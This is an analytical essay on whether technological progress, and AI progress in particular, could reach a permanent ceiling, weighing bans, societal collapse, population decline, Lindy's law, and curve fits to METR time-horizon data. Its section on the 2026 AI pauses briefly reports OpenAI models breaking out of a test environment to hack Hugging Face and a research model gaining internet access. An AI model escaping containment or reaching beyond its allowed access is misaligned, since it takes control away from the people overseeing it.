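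Worldwide bans can work. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers had affordable substitutes, and scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. Even so, factories in eastern China secretly used one of the banned gases in the 2010s, and researchers took several years to trace the emissions. Secret research would be harder to detect than secret emissions, and people who gave up progress in general would have no substitute for it.

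Each of these cases concerns a single technology, and progress in other fields can undermine a ban. People gave up little by prohibiting embryo editing in the 1990s, because the tools hardly worked. In 2012 biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap editing method with many uses, and within a few years a single laboratory could carry out the forbidden procedure. A society that wanted to rule out one transformative technology forever might therefore have to restrict many harmless fields too.

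### The AI pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They said that intense competitive pressure discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. That same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

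In September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month after one of its research models gained limited internet access, but resumed it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

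On 30 November Anthropic announced it would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continued and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation because voluntary measures were not enough.

These pauses partly meet Bostrom's first condition, since the companies were willing to slow down, though not to give up the technology. They do not meet the conditions of worldwide enforcement and permanence. They easily meet the last condition, because a company can postpone a training run without changing human life. Six companies' promises to the White House are no closer to a permanent stop. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines in December and January for auditors, board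 reviews and internal controls, but none of these measures limits what a model can do.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. But a limit above human intelligence would still allow transformative change.

A slowdown in one country could also slow its rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would have less to copy. This would help a country slow down without losing its lead, but it would not make a permanent stop work, because the followers could eventually catch up and continue on their own.

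### Collapse

Tainter, the anthropologist who thinks societies risk collapse when added complexity brings too little benefit, described the same competitive pressure among states. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988), he argued that a country that chose a simpler economy while its rivals kept growing would in effect be disarming. But he wrote mainly about collapse, an involuntary change that he defined as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, taking no more than a few decades.

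The benefit shrinks because societies tend to choose the cheapest solutions first. Later additions of officials, soldiers and specialists cost more and achieve less, and much of the spending only maintains existing conditions. Tainter gives the example of a sugar-processing plant, where removing all the organic waste costs 100 times as much as removing 30 percent of it. Eventually a society has no reserves left for a bad harvest or an invasion that it could once have survived. Some members may also decide they would be better off without the society.

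In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter applies this to Rome. The Romans paid for their early expansion with the wealth of the people they conquered, but when the conquests ended they still had to govern and defend the territory. Rome had survived major defeats by Hannibal, yet smaller losses at Adrianople in AD 378 weakened it badly. By then taxes were so heavy that some Roman subjects supported the invaders.

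The account fits Rome, but it is hard to test because nobody has measured a whole society's return on complexity. Tainter says his modern examples do not rigorously examine any economy. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), which presents a mathematical model linked to his idea, describes the debate over the origins of collapse as unresolved.

Tainter thinks that no country can collapse on its own today, because a neighbour would absorb it or a stronger power would support it. Competing states therefore have to keep putting resources into complexity, however little they get in return. This could produce a plateau if dealing with new problems used up all the gains from research. But Tainter expects such a contest to end with one state dominating the others or all of them collapsing, unless people find an abundant new source of energy, which would postpone either outcome.

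A collapse also differs from a plateau because progress could resume afterwards. Bostrom points out that every collapse so far has been local, and that advanced societies elsewhere could continue from where the failed ones stopped. If civilisation collapsed everywhere, the survivors could probably rebuild it and might then pass the old level. To impose a permanent limit, collapses would have to recur forever. Their cause would have to affect every advanced civilisation despite all attempts at prevention, yet never kill everyone.

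Diminishing returns come closer to meeting these requirements than a war or an epidemic does, since they could affect any society that tries easy solutions first. But Tainter says it is unclear from modern economics whether every society must reach diminishing returns. A rebuilt civilisation might also avoid some of its predecessor's mistakes, if enough records survived.

### A shrinking population

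Research could dwindle without any disaster if people kept having too few children to replace themselves. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) cites 2019 United Nations figures that put the average in high-income countries at 1.7. If the whole world had that birth rate and generations were 30 years apart, population would eventually fall by about 0.7 percent a year.

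Jones finds that knowledge and living standards would then level off, because research effort that keeps shrinking at a steady rate adds up to a limited total. If population and research effort both fall by 1 percent a year, all future research would add up to 100 years of work at today's rate, however long humanity survives.

If research gets no harder and capability starts by growing 1 percent a year, 100 years' worth of research raises it to about 2.7 times today's level. If research gets harder as capability rises, the same effort achieves less. In the growth equation with λ at 1, the ceiling is

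A₀ × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β),

where A₀ is capability today, g is its initial growth rate and η is the rate at which population falls. With β at 3 and both rates at 1 percent, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times today's level. Jones also tries a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2, which gives about 1.9.

The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of today's level when capability initially grows by 1 percent a year. The column for β = 0 uses the limit of the formula as β approaches zero.

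| Yearly fall in population | Research left, in years at today's rate | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22,000 | 243 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 50 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

If population falls quickly, the ceiling is low whatever the value of β. If it falls slowly, the ceiling depends heavily on how fast research gets harder. With β at 3 and a 1 percent annual fall in population, capability would make half of its remaining gains in about 49 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years when research gets harder, but those figures match a population falling by 0.5 percent a year, not the 1 percent he uses for his income estimates.)

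The result holds only if the population keeps falling. If it settled at one billion, those people would keep making discoveries, and in this model capability would have no ceiling. If today's eight billion instead declined by 1 percent a year, about 50 million would remain after 500 years and about 350,000 after 1,000. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". Capability does have a ceiling in this case, but believers in bounded progress usually imagine a future in which people carry on living much as they do now.

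Birth rates might also recover as groups that have large families grow. If 1 percent of the population belonged to groups growing by 2 percent a year while everyone else declined by 1 percent, the total would start rising again after about 130 years. This assumes that the children also have large families, which they may not. Governments could encourage births, but Jones finds that they can act too late. In one version of his model, once productivity growth has slowed to less than 0.1 percent a year, additional people contribute so few new ideas that even the best policy lets the population decline.

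Jones's basic model also treats everyone as a source of ideas. In practice, a smaller population could put a larger share of its people into research, though only until that share reached its limit. The model assumes that people never lose knowledge. If they did, living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

The most important assumption is that machines won't replace the missing researchers. Jones mentions AI as something that could keep living standards growing despite a falling population. If better tools made each researcher about 1 percent more productive every year, they would offset a 1 percent annual fall in the number of researchers, and the ceiling would disappear. The assumption is probably the least secure one behind the result, because AI systems already do some research work. Jones presents the result as a possibility that deserves more attention, not as a forecast.

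### Which of these could keep technology near its present level?

Permanent population decline could cap technology at less than three times today's level if the decline were fast enough and machines did not make up for the lost researchers. People could also deliberately stop progress at any level they chose, including today's, but nobody has yet enforced a ban on that scale, let alone a permanent one. Societal collapse could cap technology only if it recurred forever or led to extinction.

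These causes could also follow one another. A ban might last 300 years, for example, and end in a collapse from which people took another 1,000 years to recover. No single cause would then have to last forever, although research could resume in any gap between them. A few centuries of stagnation is much easier to argue for, since a long ban or a steep fall in population might be enough. But research could start again afterwards, so such a plateau would not imply a ceiling.

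## Where should one expect the ceiling when its cause is unknown?

A law of nature, rising research costs or a shrinking population could each stop progress, but nobody knows whether any of them will, or at what level. One could still guess from how long progress has lasted, the range of levels where a ceiling could lie, or the shape of the growth so far.

### Guessing from how long a trend has lasted

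Lindy's law is the rule that a process of unknown nature will probably last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a mathematical version in *Nature* in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and saw no reason to think he had come at a special time. There was therefore a 50 percent chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the Wall would stand for another one-third to three times its age, or 2.7 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

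To get the general rule, let t be the age of the process and s any number of further years. The process will last at least s more years only if its present age is at most t/(t + s) of its whole life. An observer who is equally likely to turn up at any point in that life has a t/(t + s) chance of turning up that early. Therefore

chance of lasting at least s more years = t/(t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one-half, so the median further duration is the same as the present age.

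In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser. The formula gives an 86 percent chance of another eruption within the hour if the last one was ten minutes ago, but only about a one in a billion chance if it was 100,000 years ago.

He then applies the rule to AI. Most people date the current run of progress, in which developers build ever larger systems, from 2019, so it was about seven years old when he wrote. By his rule, the run has a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years, a 25 percent chance of lasting at least another 21 years, and a 10 percent chance of lasting at least another 63.

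Alexander says the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median, and the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances that the trend is still going after one year, two years, three years and so on, which is 7/8 + 7/9 + 7/10 and so on forever. This is seven times the harmonic series without its first seven terms, so it grows without limit. The trend is still certain to end, but extremely long runs, though unlikely, are long enough to make the mean infinite. If we cap the further duration at 10,000 years, the mean is about 51 years.

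Changing the formula so that the *mean* remaining life is seven years squares the trend's chance of survival. Its chance of lasting two more years is then (7/9)², or 60 percent, so its chance of ending within that time rises from 22 to 40 percent.

### When the rule misleads

Lindy's law gives an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160, and a week-old baby an even chance of dying within a week. The law fails here because we know how long people usually live. In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves made this objection by offering Gott bets that the oldest dogs on a list, all of them over ten, would not live to twice their age.

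We can go from "an observer could arrive at any point" to a forecast for one process of known age only if we had no idea beforehand how long such processes last. More exactly, we must have thought a total life of one to ten years as likely as one of ten to 100 years, or 100 to 1,000. This inference fails for dogs because we already know roughly how long they live.

People may not be that ignorant about AI either. Part of its progress comes from the computing power used to train systems, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. Seven more years of fourfold growth would multiply it by more than 16,000, and someone would have to pay for that. Alexander mentions that forecasters who study these inputs expect the present rate to be sustainable for another few years. The rule is for people without such information, so it doesn't apply to anyone who finds that forecast convincing.

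Past success can even mean that less time remains. The rule is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians used to meet. When the journalist Albert Goldman wrote about "Lindy's Law" in 1964, it was nearly the reverse of the modern version. The comedians thought that each of them had a fixed stock of material, so whoever appeared on television most often would be finished soonest. A technology that is using up its room for improvement is more like those comedians than like the Berlin Wall.

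The answer also depends on when we start the clock, as the table shows for AI in 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First workshop on AI, 1956 | 70 | 3% |
| Breakthrough of neural networks in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Alexander's starting date, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| First "reasoning" models, 2024 | 2 | 50% |

Alexander says we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. But AI progress may have sped up in 2024, which would make the trend two years old rather than seven. The choice of starting point matters even more for technology as a whole. If progress began with the Industrial Revolution about 250 years ago, it has a 29 percent chance of ending within the next century. If it began with stone tools some three million years ago, the chance is about 1 in 30,000.

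People may also notice trends at an unrepresentative time. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 in which world population would become infinite by 2026. The population's growth rate had been rising, with interruptions, for centuries. If we count 300 years, Lindy's law would have given the rise a 3 percent chance of ending within a decade. The rise ended in the 1960s, and the projections Thorstad cites have the population leveling off at about 11 billion by 2100. Few people had modeled population growth while it was slow. They took an interest when it became spectacular, shortly before the trend changed.

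If people notice trends only in the last third of their lives, a seven-year-old trend that has attracted attention would have at most 3.5 years left, with a median of 1.4. If they notice trends only in the first third, it would have at least 14 years left. Gott warned against using his rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the beginning of the marriage. It isn't obvious whether people writing about AI in 2026 are more like the wedding guests or the population modellers.

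Even when the rule works, it predicts only that a trend will change, and the change could be an acceleration rather than a ceiling.

### Would a nearby ceiling be a coincidence?

We can also guess the ceiling's level directly. If technology could in principle improve enormously, a ceiling just above today's level looks like a strange coincidence, though how strange depends on what we assume.

Suppose the ceiling lies between today's level and 10¹⁰ times that level, and is equally likely to lie in each factor of ten (1 to 10 times today's level, 10 to 100 times, and so on). Then there is a 10 percent chance that it lies in the lowest of these ten ranges, and about a 3 percent chance that it lies within one doubling of today's level.

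Spreading the probability evenly over factors of ten is the assumption behind Lindy's law, applied to levels of capability instead of years. One attraction is that it doesn't depend on the choice of units. Engineers could measure progress in chips by how many transistors fit along a line or in a square. A tenfold rise on the first scale is a hundredfold rise on the second, but the assumption gives consistent answers on both.

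But other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption about where the ceiling lies | Chance that it is within a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| Equally likely in each factor of ten up to 1,000 | 33% |
| Equally likely in each factor of ten up to 10¹⁰ | 10% |
| Equally likely in each factor of ten up to 10⁴⁰ | 2.5% |
| Equally likely at every level up to 10¹⁰ | about 1 in a billion |
| Each factor of ten half as likely as the one before | 50% |

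The one-in-a-billion figure comes from assuming that the ceiling is as likely to lie between one and two times today's level as between a billion and a billion and one times. This puts nearly all the probability on levels close to the maximum, and it's hard to see why anyone would believe that. The 50 percent figure suits someone who wouldn't be surprised by a nearby ceiling because they think progress is as likely as not to fail at each further factor of ten, perhaps because research keeps getting more expensive.

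Physics helps set only the upper end of the range, and the room for improvement it allows differs greatly between, say, electric motors and computers. So the calculation can't show that a nearby ceiling is improbable unless we already have some idea of how progress fails.

The bounded-progress view can also be right if the ceiling is more than a factor of ten away. If fundamental change takes a thousandfold rise in capability, the view holds as long as the ceiling is below that, which has a 30 percent chance under the same even spread up to 10¹⁰.

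A starting probability of 10 percent that the ceiling is within a factor of ten would not be hard to overcome either. Suppose researchers found a slowdown across many fields, and such a slowdown was nine times as likely with a ceiling that close as with one farther away. The probability would then rise to 50 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take evidence 81 times as likely with a nearby ceiling as without one. That is strong evidence, but of an ordinary kind, and anyone who had it could reasonably dismiss the objection that a nearby ceiling would be a coincidence.

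### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

If growth were already slowing, the shape of its curve might show where the ceiling is. A group at the Wharton School tried this in early 2026 with METR's time horizons, the best-known record of AI capability.

METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It does this by fitting a curve to how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that this length, called the time horizon, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

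Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the seven-month doubling in METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and argued that the data fit an S-curve at least as well. They took 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ / (1 + e^−(ad + b)),

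where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and a and b set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, at 6 June 2025. It was already in the past.

Ge and colleagues do not give a figure for the ceiling, but a curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had one of 137 minutes. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been about twice these horizons, or roughly four hours.

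Later models passed it almost at once:

| Model | When METR published the score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Understanding AI, and the one for Mythos comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The last row is less certain because its source, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relies on a report in The Information. METR also enlarged its set of tasks twice during 2026, so the scores aren't all on quite the same scale. But the distortion would have to be tenfold to turn four hours into a working week.

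The S-curve was already out of date when it appeared. The preprint is dated 9 February, five days after METR posted GPT-5.2's score.

Ge and colleagues did call continued exponential growth plausible, and they said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast. They also presented a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the "reasoning" that developers began to train into them in 2024. Its inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough.

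That is a reasonable account of how one technology can take over from another, but the reported score for GPT-6 Astra counts against it too. Even METR's original trend, continued from GPT-5, would have reached only about eight hours by September 2026, which was too low. The conference version nevertheless has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that the aim is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

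### Why the fit went wrong

On an S-curve of this kind, the percentage growth rate equals its initial value multiplied by (1 − x/K), where x is the present level and K is the ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the rate is only 1 percent below its initial value, so we would have to detect a very small slowdown to locate a distant ceiling.

Suppose AI's time horizon is 16 hours and would double every four months with no ceiling. A ceiling of 160 hours would make the current doubling time about 4.4 months, and a ceiling of 16,000 hours would make it 4.004 months. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone was 5 to 66 hours, or nearly four doublings. A 10% difference in doubling time is too small to detect in data this uncertain. METR declines to fit S-curves for the same reason, and warns that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

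An inflection point should be easier to see, because a curve's percentage growth has halved by the time it gets there. If AI had passed one in June 2025, the doubling time should have been at least twice as long afterwards as in the early years. Faisal instead reports a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half the original seven.

Ge and colleagues could find an inflection point anyway because of how they measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. The Wharton S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes, so predicting one minute instead of two adds 1 to the total, while predicting one hour instead of two adds 3,600. The few recent models with long horizons therefore determine the curve's shape, and the first five years hardly matter. By this measure, the S-curve had an average squared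 error of 27 and METR's exponential had 340, but Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair.

Small changes in the data can move a forecast of runaway growth a long way, just as they can move an estimated ceiling. When Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had accelerated, one of the curves it tried was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and slightly different data can give a very different date.

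### How reliable are METR's longest measurements?

The later scores refute a ceiling of four hours, but they are much less precise than the earlier ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) added that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent scores by up to 20 percent. Since May, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using that month.

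On an ordinary test, a model that can do everything scores 100 percent, and progress seems to stop even if it hasn't. With METR's method, a model that succeeds at almost every task instead has too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent, so its horizon could be almost anything above the length of the longest tasks. That explains how the upper end of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could be as high as 66 hours.

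Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But they found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also think it will be difficult to extend the measure beyond the longest existing tasks, which take up to 30 hours, and see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern. This makes it harder to measure AI's remaining room for improvement in factors of ten.

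The measure is also narrow. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and puts one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer could check the answers, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR also asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results.

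AI companies' records of their own work indicate a lower level of capability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents completed an estimated 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most, far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He points out that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

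Naam is convincing about the level, but OpenAI's figures don't look like a plateau. In March, agents completed 23 percent of tasks that took two to four hours. By October, they completed 35 percent of tasks that took four to eight hours. So the length of task they could handle at the same success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

Progress inside Anthropic seems to have sped up. The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*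 (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Together, these records give no sign that AI is close to a ceiling. They also can't show how far away one is, for the same reason the Wharton S-curve failed.

### Who has to prove what?

If neither rules of thumb nor curve-fitting can locate the ceiling, it matters which side has the burden of proof.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. He writes that they need to give "many excellent reasons" to expect such extreme growth, not just show that it is physically possible or that a few considerations suggest it. Until they do, he thinks we should give the claim very little credence.

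Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will never reach some alarming level. He asks those who have a model of AI progress what it assumes about data centres and algorithms, and where they think existing models went wrong, and he asks those without a model why they aren't using Lindy's law. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that sceptics must explain why progress should stop at its present stage. Another wanted believers to compare their forecasts with the many failed predictions of the past, and to explain why their own forecasts could not have the same blind spots.

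Thorstad's demand is fair when the claim is that there will be an intelligence explosion. In one model he discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. A few years of shortening doubling times on software tasks are nowhere near enough evidence for that. But it takes much less evidence to support the claim that AI will keep improving at about its present rate for another two or three years, and the records give good reason to expect this. Doubting an explosion also isn't a reason to believe in a nearby ceiling.

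Alexander's demand is fair to anyone who says "never" or says that progress is stopping now. Ge and colleagues did roughly what he asks by writing down a testable model, and within months the simple S-curve had clearly failed.

Lindy's law, Alexander's alternative for people without a model, is weaker than he suggests. Suppose AI would need ten more years at its present rate to reach the alarming level. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has only a 7/17, or 41 percent, chance of lasting that long. A doubter could therefore say, without needing a model of data centres, that the trend will probably change first. But the rule doesn't justify saying that AI will never reach that level, because progress might speed up, or slow down and get there later.

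The bounded-progress view also needs a model, since it rules out transformative change from every technology, not only AI. Ignorance might justify giving a nearby ceiling a probability of 10 percent, or even 50 percent on the more pessimistic assumption in the table, but it can't justify certainty that there is or isn't one.

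## When does accumulated progress change human life fundamentally?

Technology could improve without limit and still leave human life much as it is, because the total benefit of those improvements may be limited. For example, a journey of 3,000 kilometres takes 30 hours at 100 kilometres an hour. Travelling ten times as fast saves 27 hours, and another tenfold increase saves 2.7 hours. Further increases in speed, however large, can save no more than the remaining 18 minutes.

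Someone can therefore accept large gains in capability and still deny transformative change. They might think further gains will matter little, or that institutions will take too long to use them. They might also think people should refuse these gains, which is a value judgement rather than a forecast.

### Where does a fundamental change begin?

Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it meets at least one of the criteria below, or involves some other change of similar size.

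| Criterion | The world today |
|---|---|
| More than a trillion people | About 8.3 billion, so a 120-fold rise |
| Life expectancy above 500 years | About 73 years, so a sevenfold rise |
| A large fraction of people more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum in cognitive capacity | Nobody, by definition |
| Near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time | Partial control of sight and hearing, through screens and headphones |
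| Psychological suffering is rare | Suffering is common |

All five are matters of degree. Nothing special happens when the trillionth person is born or when life expectancy goes from 499 to 501. The cognitive criterion is less precise than it looks. A standard deviation on IQ tests is usually 15 points, and if scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest among 8.3 billion people would be about 195. The threshold, two standard deviations higher, would be about 225. But IQ tests rank people against one another, so a score of 225 has no clear meaning when there is nobody to compare it with. Control over the senses and freedom from suffering have no agreed units, though both can increase gradually.

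Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary. It is also broad, because meeting one criterion is enough. A trillion people in space settlements, each living just as people do now, would count as posthuman on population alone. Anyone who denies that a posthuman condition will ever arrive has to deny that any of the criteria will ever be met.

The definition is also demanding. A life expectancy of 150 would not qualify, even though it would double today's figure, and the world's life expectancy has only about doubled since 1900. Bostrom accepts that language, agriculture and perhaps the Industrial Revolution significantly changed the human condition, but he still classes present-day life as human rather than posthuman. Someone could therefore expect another change as large as the Industrial Revolution and still deny that a posthuman future is coming, whereas people who hold the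 bounded-progress view deny both.

### Changes that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon makes the best-known argument that technology has already had its largest effects. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed daily life in ways that can't be repeated. In 1870 most American women carried tons of water into the house by hand every year. By 1970 nearly every home had taps, an indoor toilet and electric light. Later inventions can't free people from carrying water when they already have taps, or make a house comfortable all year when heating and air conditioning already do. Travellers went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, but today's airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

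In a 2012 paper, Gordon asked readers to choose between keeping everything invented up to 2002, including laptops and plumbing, but nothing newer, and having the following decade's inventions as well but giving up running water and indoor toilets. He expected people to keep running water and toilets, and most probably would.

Gordon also points out that American total factor productivity grew about three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as it did from 1970 to 2014, though some critics deny that this statistic measures innovation. He still expected output per hour to rise by 1.2 percent a year until 2040, or about 35 percent in 25 years. If that rate somehow lasted 1,000 years, output per hour would rise about 150,000-fold.

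Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, makes a similar complaint by comparing his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, a philosopher born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. He granted that computing and the contraceptive pill had mattered a great deal, but wrote that men had walked on the moon "with little to come of it" and that biotechnology had so far not affected his life at all.

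The comparison has some flaws. Nordmann's grandmother had about 80 years to see things change, and he had had 52. He also wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued practically unabated, but the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States fell by more than half between 1970 and 2008. One reader of his article agreed with him at first, but changed his mind after listing developments since about 1957, including pacemakers, brain scans, container shipping, cheap air travel and the internet. Another noticed that the illustrated timeline had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, and objected that any such picture depends on which inventions the artist selects.

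These objections narrow the gap without closing it. Most people would still give up the internet before they gave up clean water.

### Inventions that nobody has made yet

Even if Gordon and Nordmann are entirely right about the past, they have compared only existing inventions, and nobody can compare running water with a medical treatment that doesn't exist yet. Someone in 1870 could have argued that the telegraph and the railway had already brought the big gains and that later inventions would only refine them. They would have been roughly right about the speed of messages but wrong about medicine, lighting and housework.

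Gordon observes that some changes, such as no longer having to carry water, can happen only once. This is also true of changes that have not happened yet, such as bringing ageing under control. To support the bounded-progress view, Gordon would need to show that no large changes of this kind remain, and Bostrom's criteria are largely a list of ones that could still happen.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have done well to think about what an industrial world might look like, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile (quoted on the legal review site Jotwell).

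An invention's effects are hard to foresee even after it exists. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of AI companions, whose popularity surprised most observers. The widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections, by contrast, had not materialised when the guide was published. This uncertainty doesn't favour either side. Future inventions may matter less than plumbing, but a ranking of past inventions can't show that they will.

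Nordmann's stronger argument is that slow progress in some fields can limit the benefits of fast progress in another. Small devices called "labs on a chip" can take many more measurements from a drop of blood than older equipment could, and enthusiasts expected them to transform diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more physiological information than they could use, and that extra measurements would do little good without great advances in pathology, physiology and other fields. This bottleneck could explain why a technology that improves a thousandfold hardly changes medicine for decades, but the effect may come once the other fields catch up.

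### Slow change and small change

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions are a bottleneck for AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the steps they have in mind. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Buying more computer chips can speed up the first step but does much less to speed up the last.

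Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as the historical model in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant building a new one.

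AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence before disputing it. They had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in practice. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text and images on request, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

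AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, answers that the speed of change depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy an approved sepsis tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group also thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces are the only adopters that matter much. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own systems in research, so they could automate that research without waiting for hospitals to reorganise.

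The figures on doctors are weaker evidence than they seem, because a doctor can use a chatbot to check a treatment plan while the hospital runs as before, like a factory that attaches a new motor to its old shafts. The argument about AI companies is stronger because those companies can reorganise quickly. But it depends heavily on the group's forecast that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, which the group calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

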